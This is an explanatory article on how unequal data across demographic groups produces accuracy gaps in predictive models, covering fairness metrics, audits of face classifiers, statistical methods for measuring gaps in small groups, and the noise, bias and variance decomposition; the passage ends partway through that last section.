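# Unequal data across groups and the gaps it causes in predictive models

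## What unequal data is, and what counts as a performance gap

A predictive model is a rule that turns recorded facts about a person or thing into an estimate of something not yet known. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will die in intensive care, and banks use them to estimate which borrowers will default. The estimates are often less accurate for some groups than for others. One common reason is that there is less data on those groups, or the data is of lower quality. The subject belongs to algorithmic fairness, a field that draws on statistics, computer science and law.

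A predictive model uses recorded facts, such as age or blood pressure, to predict an outcome. These facts are called features. Developers build the model from a training set, a collection of past cases whose features and outcomes are already known. A computer adjusts the model until its predictions fit those cases closely, as measured by the loss, a score of how wrong a prediction is. A model can fit its training cases by picking up coincidences in them, so developers judge it on a test set of cases that they held back. A group is a part of the population that shares an attribute such as sex, ethnicity or age, and a group's error is the average loss over its test cases.

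### Four kinds of data shortfall

We can picture the data as a table, with a row for each person, a column for each feature and a last column for the outcome. One group's part of the table can be worse than another's in four ways: it can have fewer rows, a column missing altogether, a noisier column, or scattered empty cells.

The most familiar kind of unequal data is a group with too few rows. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested models on three sets of medical records. In one set, from an American intensive care unit, 71% of patients were White and 2% were Asian. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) call a group's share of the training rows its allocation, and warn that a head-count is an imperfect proxy for representation. For example, two hundred patients from a single clinic may resemble one another far more than they resemble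 the rest of their group.

For an absent column, think of a bank that scores applicants partly on their past borrowing in the country. Someone who immigrated last year has no such history, however punctually they paid their debts abroad, and the column is blank for nearly everyone in the same position. (College basketball, where some features exist for one tournament and not for the other, gets a section of its own below.)

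A column can also have no missing values and still be less informative about one group. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle measured in the blood. The estimate is less reliable for frail patients with little muscle, many of whom are old. Roller and colleagues suggest this may be one reason their model for predicting the failure of transplanted kidneys did worse on older patients.

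Scattered empty cells often result from haste. An ambulance crew treating an injured stranger, for example, may not record the patient's age. In records from a German emergency department, the same researchers' triage model identified 86% of the most urgent cases overall, but only 67% among patients with no recorded age. The missing age may not fully explain the gap, since these patients probably differ from the others in other ways too.

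### A shortfall is not yet a gap

A data shortfall is a fact about the records. Often it takes nothing more than counting rows and blanks to find one, and no model need exist. A performance gap is a fact about predictions, and it exists only relative to a particular model and a particular measure. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, write it as an absolute difference,

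gap = | cost for group 0 − cost for group 1 |,

where the cost can be any of the error measures defined below.

Unequal data and performance gaps are different things, though people often conflate them by assuming that less data must mean worse predictions. Roller and colleagues scored their mortality model on the intensive care records by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.89 overall, 0.91 for Asian patients (2% of the data), 0.97 for Hispanic patients (3%) and 0.86 for Black patients (9%). The high scores for the two smallest groups rest on few deaths and deserve little weight on their own, and a significance test found no reliable difference between White and Asian patients. The test did find a reliable difference between White and Black patients. The number of rows cannot fully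 explain that gap, because Black patients had several times as many rows as Asian or Hispanic patients.

A performance gap can also occur without any shortfall in the data. Suppose two groups have ten thousand rows each, with the same columns, equal accuracy and no missing values. In one group the illness follows closely from blood pressure, but in the other it depends mostly on something that isn't measured in either group. Even the best possible model will then make more mistakes in the second group. Chen and colleagues use "noise" for the part of the error that no model can remove, and separate it from statistical bias and variance, a distinction which a later section covers.

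### The measures

Suppose a test set contains 200 patients from one group, of whom 40 die. The model flags 50 patients as likely to die, and 30 of them do. It has therefore raised 20 false alarms and missed 10 deaths.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | wrong predictions among all cases | 30 of 200, or 15% |
| False positive rate | flagged cases among those without the outcome | 20 of 160, or 12.5% |
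| False negative rate | missed cases among those with the outcome | 10 of 40, or 25% |
| Positive predictive value | cases with the outcome among those flagged | 30 of 50, or 60% |

The choice of denominator matters. A model that flagged nobody here would have an error rate of 20%, not much worse than 15%, but a false negative rate of 100%.

When the outcome is a quantity, such as days in hospital, the usual measure is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between prediction and truth, averaged over the group. Predictions of 3 and 8 days for stays of 5 and 7 days give (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones with the same total.

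Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no, and log loss is a way to score these predictions. If the model gives probability p to an outcome, the loss is −ln(p) when the outcome happens and −ln(1 − p) when it does not. A forecast of 90% has a loss of 0.11 if the outcome happens and 2.30 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.69 either way. Confident mistakes add a lot to the loss, so a group can have a high log loss even though most of its predictions fall on the right side of 50%.

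A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Among people who receive a score of 30%, for example, about 30 in every hundred should turn out to have the outcome. For a model to be calibrated within groups, this has to hold in each group separately. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy, because a model that gives every member of a group that group's average rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between people in the group.

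*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds, a standard for comparing groups. Among people with the same true outcome, the prediction must not depend on the group. For yes-or-no predictions, this means both groups must have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. A perfect predictor meets this standard, but so does one that gives everyone the same answer, so equal error rates alone do not show that a model is useful.

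### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

When the outcome is more common in one group than in the other and prediction is imperfect, a model cannot in general be calibrated in both groups and also have equal error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this for probability scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. In place of equal error rates, they used equal average scores across the two groups among people with the same outcome. Chouldechova (2017) proved a similar result for yes-or-no flags in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, using equal positive predictive values in place of calibration.

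Chouldechova's argument takes one line of algebra. Write p for the share of a group that has the outcome, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Her case was COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In records from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose, using invented figures, that a flag has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. By the formula, the false positive rate would then be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Collecting more rows or filling in missing values would change this only if it made the predictions better. A difference in false positive rates is therefore weak evidence of a data shortfall until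 one has compared how common the outcome is in each group.

### How the idea entered fairness research

Concern about under-recorded people predates most of these definitions. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* draws on the researcher Kate Crawford, who had warned of "dark zones or shadows" in large data sets, where some communities hardly appear. Her example was Street Bump, a Boston city app that located potholes from the jolts registered by drivers' smartphones, and so recorded fewer potholes in neighbourhoods with fewer smartphones. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) applied the point to American employment law. They argued that decisions based on data can discriminate without anyone intending it, and that discrimination law, much of it built around intent and explicit classification, was poorly equipped to deal with this.

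An audit of commercial software made the subject widely known. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three products that label a photographed face as male or female. Existing test sets were of little use for comparing skin types because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. So they assembled their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist made the final skin-type labels. The results below date from spring 2017, and all three companies have since replaced the versions tested.

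| Error rate, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The overall error rate in the last column hides most of the variation in the other four. Rolf and colleagues write overall error as an average of the group errors, with each group weighted by its share of the population. Darker women were 21.3% of the portraits, so they contributed 0.213 × 20.8, or 4.4 points, to Microsoft's overall error of 6.3%. About a fifth of the portraits therefore accounted for about 70% of the errors. The same product would have had a much lower overall error rate on a test set with few darker women.

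*Gender Shades* is weaker evidence that unbalanced training data causes gaps than its frequent citation as proof suggests. The skewed collections that Buolamwini and Gebru examined were public test sets, and none of the companies whose systems they tested disclosed its training data. The researchers could partly rule out image quality as another explanation. Portraits from the African parliaments were generally lower in quality than the European ones, so they repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose portraits were sharp and consistent and showed people of many skin types. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They suggested that darker skin might go along with facial shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

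A follow-up audit, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), gives that suggestion some support. It repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Error on darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error had fallen too. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, but IBM's was still 16.7 points. Two companies that the original audit had not named did much worse. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

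Since the portraits were the same, most of the original gap at Microsoft and Face++ must have come from the old models failing to use information in the pictures, rather than from information missing from them. Microsoft and IBM both mentioned better training data when they announced their updates, but neither published enough detail to separate the effect of new data from that of new methods. The companies may also have tuned their products to portraits of this kind.

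Progress on this task did not extend to all others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. On that task, false positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. More recently, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, collected 10,318 images, with consent, of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. They used the images to test general-purpose models and models for eight specific tasks, such as finding faces and estimating body poses. They confirmed gaps that others had reported and found one that had gone unnoticed, lower performance for older people.

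Even in the original task, accuracy still depends heavily on the classifier. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports a test of three openly available classifiers on two sets of AI-generated faces. On neutral faces of Black women, InsightFace was right 39.5% of the time in one set and 58.5% in the other, and DeepFace 32.5% and 58.5%. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. FairFace scored at least 95.5% for women of every racial category. For commercial products, *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (Silva and Valença, 2026) reports that Google had removed gender labels from its image service, while Amazon and Face++ were still not open about their training data. Outsiders can therefore measure the gap in the Amazon and Face++ products, much as Buolamwini and Gebru did, but cannot inspect the training data.

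## Measuring the gap between groups

Disaggregated evaluation means sorting the test cases by group and averaging the model's loss within each group. The main difficulty is that some groups have too few test cases for a precise estimate. A hospital with few training cases from a group usually has few test cases from it too, since both come from the same records. The model's error is therefore hardest to measure for the groups most likely to suffer from a data shortfall.

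### Scoring a model group by group

An evaluator first has to choose the groups. Comparing women with men, and then Black people with white people, can miss a problem that affects only particular combinations of sex and race. Suppose a model errs on 5% of white women and Black men but on 15% of Black women and white men, and the four groups are the same size. Its error rate is then 10% for women, men, Black people and white people.

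Dividing the data by several attributes at once exposes the gaps, but the groups quickly become small. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew a test set of 5,000 patients from American hospital records on diabetes. It included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by race, sex and four age bands gave 32 groups. Eight of these had fewer than ten patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

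The measure should depend on how the model is used. In the diabetes example, the model was used to refer the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk of readmission to a care programme, so the false negative rate mattered. But that rate is calculated only from people who had the outcome. If 20 people in a group of 100 have it and the model misses five of them, the rate is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 44%.

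Test cases should resemble the people the model will be used on, and they should be independent of one another. Herlihy and colleagues also reanalysed a test of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. When they treated every snippet as independent, race and sex seemed to interact, so that the error for a group such as Black men differed from the sum of a race effect and a sex effect. When they first averaged each speaker's snippets, the effects of race and sex remained, but the evidence for an interaction disappeared.

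With those choices made, the evaluator computes each group's score and its uncertainty. For an accuracy a measured on n people, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is

standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n).

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Over many repeated test sets, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true accuracy. Suppose a model is right for 85% of 5,000 people in one group and 80% of 100 people in another.

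| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 5,000 | 100 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Standard error | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| 95% interval | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.72 to 0.88 |

The standard error of the gap is √(0.005² + 0.040²), or about 0.040, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. The gap of 5 points has an interval from −3 to 13 points, so the data do not establish that a gap exists. Testing another 5,000 people from the larger group would barely narrow that interval.

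An evaluator needs about 500 people from the smaller group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gap in accuracy (80% power). This figure comes from (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05², which assumes accuracy near 80% and treats the larger group's accuracy as known. Allowing for uncertainty in the larger group's accuracy raises the number to about 545. With only 100 people, the power is about 24%, so the test would miss a real five-point gap about three times out of four. Detecting a gap half that size with 80% power would take at least four times as many people as a five-point gap does.

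When a test has so little power, failing to find a gap is weak evidence of equality. One solution is to decide in advance how large a difference is tolerable and check whether the whole interval falls within that limit. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, did this for their own company's product, which recommends that a health insurer approve a treatment or send the request to a human reviewer. They counted a disagreement with trained nurses as an error and set the limit at five percentage points in either direction.

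The comparison by sex covered 6,505 cases. The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to 0.7 points, well inside the band. But the patient's race appeared in the documents for only 920 of the 7,166 cases. The error rates were 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, and the interval ran from −4.8 to 3.7 points. That is just inside the band, but the power to detect a five-point gap was only 51%, and the intervals extended beyond the band once the researchers adjusted for the medical guideline that applied to each case and for one other attribute. They called the result for race inconclusive, which seems right. The band is generous, because with error rates near 6%, one group's error rate could be almost twice another's and the difference would still fall within it.

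### Why estimated gaps are too large on average

Small test sets also push gap estimates upwards. Take two groups of 100 people for whom a model has exactly the same true accuracy, 0.80. By chance, one group will usually score a little higher than the other. The gap is an absolute difference, so it comes out positive whichever group is ahead, and these chance differences don't cancel out over repeated tests. On average the observed gap is

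√(2/π) × √(0.04² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 points, when the true gap is zero. With 1,000 people in each group it would still be 1.4 points.

The problem grows with the number of groups if the evaluator reports the difference between the best and the worst. For ten groups of 100 test cases each, all with a true accuracy of 0.80, that difference averages about 12 percentage points. Which group is worst served can also change from run to run. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) ran audits on American census data and compared pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed, which determines the rows sampled. The worst-served combination of race and sex changed in 58% of those comparisons, even though Tomar had excluded combinations with fewer than 25 test cases.

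*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways of summarising differences across many groups, including the difference between best and worst and the average distance from the mean. In simulations, all six came out too high. This error can also distort comparisons between attributes. If the same 5,000 people fall into 15 age bands and 40 languages, a model that is equally accurate for everyone will tend to look more unequal by language than by age, because the language groups are smaller. Lum and colleagues noted that two software packages for these evaluations, Microsoft's Fairlearn and LinkedIn's LiFT, reported such summaries without any measure of uncertainty.

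Their correction uses the variance of the group scores (here simply a measure of how spread out the scores are), because its inflation has an exact formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

The evaluator can estimate the last term and subtract it, a method that the statistician William Cochran introduced in 1954 for a different purpose. Suppose there are 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 0.80. Each squared standard error is 0.16/50 = 0.0032, so the observed variance will also be about 0.0032, a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, even though the model serves every group equally well. Subtracting 0.0032 brings the estimate to about zero. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

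An interval for the corrected variance needs more care. The usual tool is the bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from the observed cases and recalculates the result each time. But the observed scores already contain chance error, and redrawing adds a second layer of it. For a true accuracy of μ, the sampling variance of a redrawn group score is

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²,

almost double the original μ(1 − μ)/n. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of this larger quantity, and call the result double-corrected. They tested it on 100 simulated groups, with 1,000 repetitions of each scenario. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true variance; a sound method should score about 95%.

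| Scenario | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal group sizes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, unequal group sizes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracy, equal group sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal group sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction can change the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult data set, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then measured how much its true positive rate, the share of high earners it identified, varied by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals for this variation excluded zero in both cases, while the double-corrected intervals included it. The uncorrected result is weak evidence of a gap, because an observed variance is above zero whenever any two groups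 have different scores. The corrected result doesn't rule out a real gap, since the oldest age band made up just 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people.

### Estimating accuracy for very small groups

A corrected variance measures how much the scores differ overall, but not how well the model does for a particular group, such as Hispanic women over 80. With six test cases, the ordinary methods fail. If the model is right about all six, the formula above gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width. Herlihy and colleagues instead pool the data, estimating the variance of individual results across all groups and dividing it by the size of the group in question. If the overall accuracy is 0.85, six cases then give a margin of about 29 points either way, which reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to be of much use.

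Better estimates for tiny groups have to borrow information from other groups. The simplest approach, called shrinkage, pulls each observed score towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the group is small. One version, empirical Bayes, uses

estimate = average + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (observed score − average),

where σ is the group's standard error and τ is the typical true spread between groups. Suppose the average accuracy is 0.85, τ is 3 points, and the model is right for 17 of 25 people in one group, or 68%. The fraction is about 0.15, so the estimate for that group is 0.82. A group of 2,500 people with the same 68% would have a fraction of about 0.95 and an estimate of 0.69.

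The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues makes use of what the groups have in common. It models a group's score as a baseline plus adjustments for its race, its age band and its sex, a further adjustment for that exact combination, and adjustments for averages such as the group's number of earlier hospital stays. So Hispanic women over 80 borrow from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. The computer chooses the adjustments θ to minimise

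Σ (estimated score − observed score)²/σ² + λ Σ |θ|,

where the first sum runs over the groups and the second over the adjustments. Dividing by σ² gives small, noisy groups less influence, and the second term penalises adjustments that do little to improve the fit. With λ at zero, the method returns the raw group scores. With a very large λ, every group gets the same score. Herlihy and colleagues set λ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to nine tenths of the data and checking it on the rest.

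The estimates were tested on 20 samples of 5,000 drawn from 73,988 hospital admissions, with the results from the full data taken as the truth. Structured regression was much more accurate than the raw scores, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Empirical Bayes and an older shrinkage method, James–Stein, did about as well, but the regression has the advantage of providing usable intervals. These were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

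Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation in the false negative rate between groups. They attributed this to small samples and warned against reading it as evidence of equality. They did find differences in accuracy, false positive rate and the share of patients referred, which the patients' clinical histories did not fully explain.

Shrinkage reduces the error of the estimates on average, but if the model really does fail one small group, shrinkage makes that failure look milder. In the example above, a group whose true accuracy was 0.68 would appear at 0.82. An evaluator who sees an alarming raw score in a tiny group should collect more test cases from it before trusting either the raw score or the shrunken one.

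### Searching for groups that nobody named

In the methods so far, the evaluator chooses the groups and may overlook people for whom the model does badly, such as patients with a particular combination of age, blood pressure and medical history. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) proposes a search method called the unfairness tree. Despite its name, the method looks for differences in performance, and the paper leaves open whether any particular difference is unfair.

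For each recorded feature, such as age, the method sorts patients from youngest to oldest and keeps two running totals: the share of all deaths so far and the share of all predicted deaths so far. If the predictions are right at every age, the two totals rise together. If patients under 60 account for 30% of the deaths but only 20% of the predicted deaths, the gap between the totals is 10 points at age 60. The method compares the largest gap with those produced by 500 random shuffles of the patients' ages. It picks the feature with the strongest evidence of a gap, after allowing for the number of features tested, and splits the patients where that gap is largest. It repeats the search within each part until no feature passes the test or the tree is five levels deep.

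Treatment complicates the comparison. If doctors give an effective drug to the patients whom a model flags, fewer of them die, and an accurate prediction of their risk looks too high. Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate what would have happened to each patient under a fixed reference treatment. These estimates are most believable in a randomised trial, where doctors' judgement doesn't determine who gets which drug.

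In simulations with 1,000 patients and no real differences, the tree made a split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. With the largest simulated errors, it made a split 94% of the time. Those errors would turn a true risk of 30% into a prediction of about 41% for the worst-affected patients. The tree was worse at detecting small errors and at finding the exact combination of features behind an error.

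Neher and Wolfson then applied the method to GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in the early 1990s, using data from 30,510 patients who had received one of two clot-dissolving drugs. They fitted six models of death within 30 days, ranging from a formula with only age and a grade of heart failure to a random forest with 17 features. The models performed similarly overall. For all six, the chance that the model assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived was between 0.78 and 0.82.

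The trees showed differences that these averages concealed. One of the more detailed models underestimated the risk of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had a long time to relief and no earlier cardiovascular disease, and overestimated the risk of 5,993 American patients with less severe signs. Each group made up more than a quarter of the evaluated patients, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain either error. Age, sex, blood pressure and the grade of heart failure appeared repeatedly in the trees across models and measures.

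This kind of search can also inflate error estimates, because the tree selects groups whose errors look large, partly by chance. Neher and Wolfson held out a fifth of the patients and found that the errors in the discovered groups correlated strongly with the errors in the held-out data, at least for groups of 50 or more. They still describe the estimates as exploratory, since ordinary confidence intervals are not valid for groups selected using the same data. It is safer to treat a discovered group as a hypothesis and measure its error again on new patients.

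### Incomplete records and missing group labels

Many evaluators discard test cases with missing values. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) criticises fairness research for reporting results as if those cases did not exist. *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data* (Zhang and Long, 2021) studies the effects of using only complete records, which may differ substantially from the full data. A model can be equally accurate for two groups on complete records but less accurate for one of them on the full data.

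Suppose a model is right for 88% of people with complete records and 70% of people with incomplete ones, in both groups. If 5% of one group and 30% of the other have incomplete records, overall accuracy is 87.1% for the first group and 82.6% for the second. Testing only on complete records would miss this 4.5-point difference. It would also have excluded the emergency patients with no recorded age, for whom the triage model in the previous section performed worse.

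Sometimes a dataset does not record which group each person belongs to. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons: many American financial institutions may not legally collect data on race or sex, France does not collect racial statistics, and people may not want to tell a large institution about their sexual orientation. Auditors often estimate the group instead. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, for example, combines a person's surname and address with census figures to give a probability for each racial category. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used estimated race to detect disparities in car loans.

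*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that estimated group labels can distort a gap in either direction. Random mistakes make the gap look smaller. If two groups are equal in size and the method mislabels 20% of each at random, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 6, because each labelled group includes members of the other. But the mistakes are rarely random. A method based on addresses will identify Black borrowers most reliably in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If a credit model is also least accurate in those neighbourhoods, the gap may look larger than it is.

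Dong and Wang also object on moral grounds to predicting someone's gender from a name or a face. They argue that it undermines that person's right to define their own gender and harms transgender and nonbinary people in particular. Yet they accept that such predictions can validly measure discrimination against women in aggregate, since much of it depends on how others perceive a person. These methods cannot measure discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people. Dong and Wang advise estimating gender only when the audit would help to reduce discrimination and no other reasonable method is available.

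An auditor can also calculate the range of gaps that the available data allow, without guessing individual labels. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) does this by combining separate, incomplete data sets. For instance, a company may know its model's errors by postcode, while a census gives the ethnic make-up of each postcode. If a postcode has 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, and the model is wrong about 20 people, anywhere from none to all of those 20 could be in B, so B's error rate is between 0% and 50%. In a postcode with 95 people from A and 5 from B, the same 20 errors put A's rate between 16% and 21%. The range is therefore narrower for a group that lives mostly apart from others than for one that is thinly spread.

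An audit's recommendation can change when group labels are missing, but it can also change when the audit is rerun with every label present. Tomar had an audit choose between five ways of building a model, and hid group labels from the training process to see whether the choice changed. It changed in 37% of comparisons, and in 54% when the audit was rerun with all labels and a new random seed. The reruns also drew new rows, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The experiment is evidence that audit recommendations are noisy, but it does not show that labels are dispensable, because Tomar always kept the true labels for measuring the gaps.

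Audits published under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, compare how often a tool favours each group rather than how accurate it is. The law requires these audits to state how many people have no recorded category. The city's rules let auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of the data, so the smallest groups can be missing from the report.

### Why the best possible model can still show a gap

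In the previous section's example, even the best possible model makes more mistakes in one group, because illness in that group depends on something unmeasured. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that if the groups' data differ in any of several ways, a model that is the best possible for every group will usually still score differently across them.

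Imagine an illness whose risk depends only on blood pressure, in the same way for everyone. People with normal pressure have a 5% risk and people with high pressure a 40% risk. The best yes-or-no prediction is "no" for all of them, which is wrong for 5% of the people with normal pressure and 40% of the people with high pressure. If 10% of group A and 50% of group B have high pressure, the error is 8.5% in A and 22.5% in B. That is a gap of 14 points, and no model using blood pressure alone could reduce either figure. (How to estimate this irreducible noise in real data is a matter for the next section, and whether anyone should try to equalise such gaps is a matter for a later one.)

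Pfohl and colleagues suggest a controlled evaluation alongside the ordinary one. The evaluator reweights the whole population to have the same mix of features as group B, then compares its error with B's actual error. In the example both are 22.5%, so the difference in blood pressure accounts for all of B's higher error. The right thing to control for depends on how the groups differ. If the illness is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it, the evaluator should match the groups on the outcome, which works only if the model does not use group membership as a feature. If the same blood pressure means a different risk in each group, neither kind of matching will generally explain the gap.

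In a task that used US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, differences in features explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups. They explained less of the gap when the task was to predict enrolment in public health insurance from census data. In the insurance task, adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same features implied different chances of enrolment in different groups.

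However, a controlled evaluation can miss a gap caused by unequal data. Suppose high blood pressure is more common in group B, but the training set included few people from that group. The model then saw few cases of high blood pressure and predicts equally poorly for people who have it in either group. Matching on blood pressure makes the gap between the groups disappear, even though more training data from group B would have reduced the original gap. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate errors due to poor fit from errors that even the best model would make.

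All of this assumes that the test cases represent the people on whom the model will be used. If they do not, the test can show a false gap. Suppose 10% of each group has high blood pressure, but group B's test cases come from a specialist clinic where half the patients have it. The test will show the same 14-point gap as before, even though the model is equally accurate for both groups in the population.

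Unrepresentative data can also hide a gap. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 people have a disease in both groups, but doctors miss half of the cases in group B, and those people never enter the records. The records then show a rate of 10% in A and about 5% in B. A model trained on them will learn those rates and appear well calibrated in both groups on any test set from the same source, while underestimating the true risk in B by about half. More records of the same kind would make the estimate for B more precise without correcting it. Finding the error requires outside evidence about who is missing, such as a survey that tests people whether or not they have seen a doctor.

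## Splitting a gap into noise, bias and variance

A hospital that has confirmed a real gap between groups could try to narrow it by recording more about each patient, switching to a different kind of model, or collecting more cases from the group with the higher error. Each option costs money, and the wrong one may leave the gap as wide as before. To guide the choice, Chen and colleagues proposed splitting each group's error into noise, statistical bias and variance, and matching each part to a remedy.

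### What each part measures

Suppose the hospital repeatedly drew a new training set of the same size from the same population, trained a new model on it, and predicted the same patient's length of stay. The predictions would vary because each training set would contain different people. Their average is called the main prediction, ỹ, and a single model's prediction is ŷ. The best possible prediction, y*, is the true average stay among all patients in that patient's group with the same recorded features. The patient's actual stay is Y. With L for the loss and E for an average, the parts are as follows.

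| Part | Definition | In words | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | N = E[L(y*, Y)] | how far outcomes fall from the best possible prediction | more features |
| Statistical bias | B = L(y*, ỹ) | how far the main prediction falls from the best possible one | a more flexible model |
| Variance | V = E[L(ỹ, ŷ)] | how far single models fall from the main prediction | more examples |

For example, patients with a certain record stay 6 days on average, and the average squared difference between their individual stays and 6 is 4. The models predict 7 days on average, and the average squared difference between individual models' predictions and 7 is 2. The noise is 4, the statistical bias is (7 − 6)² = 1 and the variance is 2, so the expected squared error is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7.

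Averaging over everyone in a group gives that group's expected error, and subtracting one group from the other gives the gap:

expected error of group a = N_a + B_a + V_a

gap = | (N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) |.

Noise is the effect of everything the hospital did not record, so adding more patients to the data will not reduce it. If patients who live alone stay longer, but the hospital does not record who lives alone, adding that variable might help.

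Statistical bias arises when a model's form cannot match the true pattern. A straight line cannot follow a risk that is high in infancy, low in middle age and high again in old age. It may fit well for a group whose members are nearly all middle-aged, but badly for a group that spans all ages. More rows would make the estimate of that line more precise but would not reduce the bias.

Variance comes from coincidences in the training set, which matter less as examples accumulate. Chen and colleagues add that a group can have high variance because its members' features are more spread out. Remedies for bias and variance can conflict. A more flexible model usually has less statistical bias but picks up more coincidences, which is a bad tradeoff for a group with few rows.

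### The correction for yes-or-no predictions

Noise, bias and variance add up to the total under squared error but not under the error rate, because a model that departs from the best possible prediction will sometimes be right by luck.

For patients with a 30% chance of dying, the best possible prediction is survival, which is wrong 30% of the time. If 80% of training sets lead to a model that predicts survival, the main prediction (here the majority vote) is also survival. The noise is 0.3, the statistical bias is 0 and the variance is 0.2. These add up to 0.5, but the true expected error is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.

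The theorem of Chen and colleagues, which builds on earlier work by Pedro Domingos, corrects for this with two multipliers. The noise is multiplied by 2q − 1, where q is the share of models that make the best possible prediction. The variance is multiplied by 1 if the majority vote is the best possible prediction, and by −1 otherwise. In the example, noise, bias and variance then add up to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.38. If only 20% of training sets led to a prediction of survival, the sum would be −0.6 × 0.3 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.62. Variance lowers the error in this second case because the models that disagree with the majority make the best possible prediction.

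Rearranging the terms gives a simpler formula for a single type of patient:

expected error = N + (1 − q)(1 − 2N).

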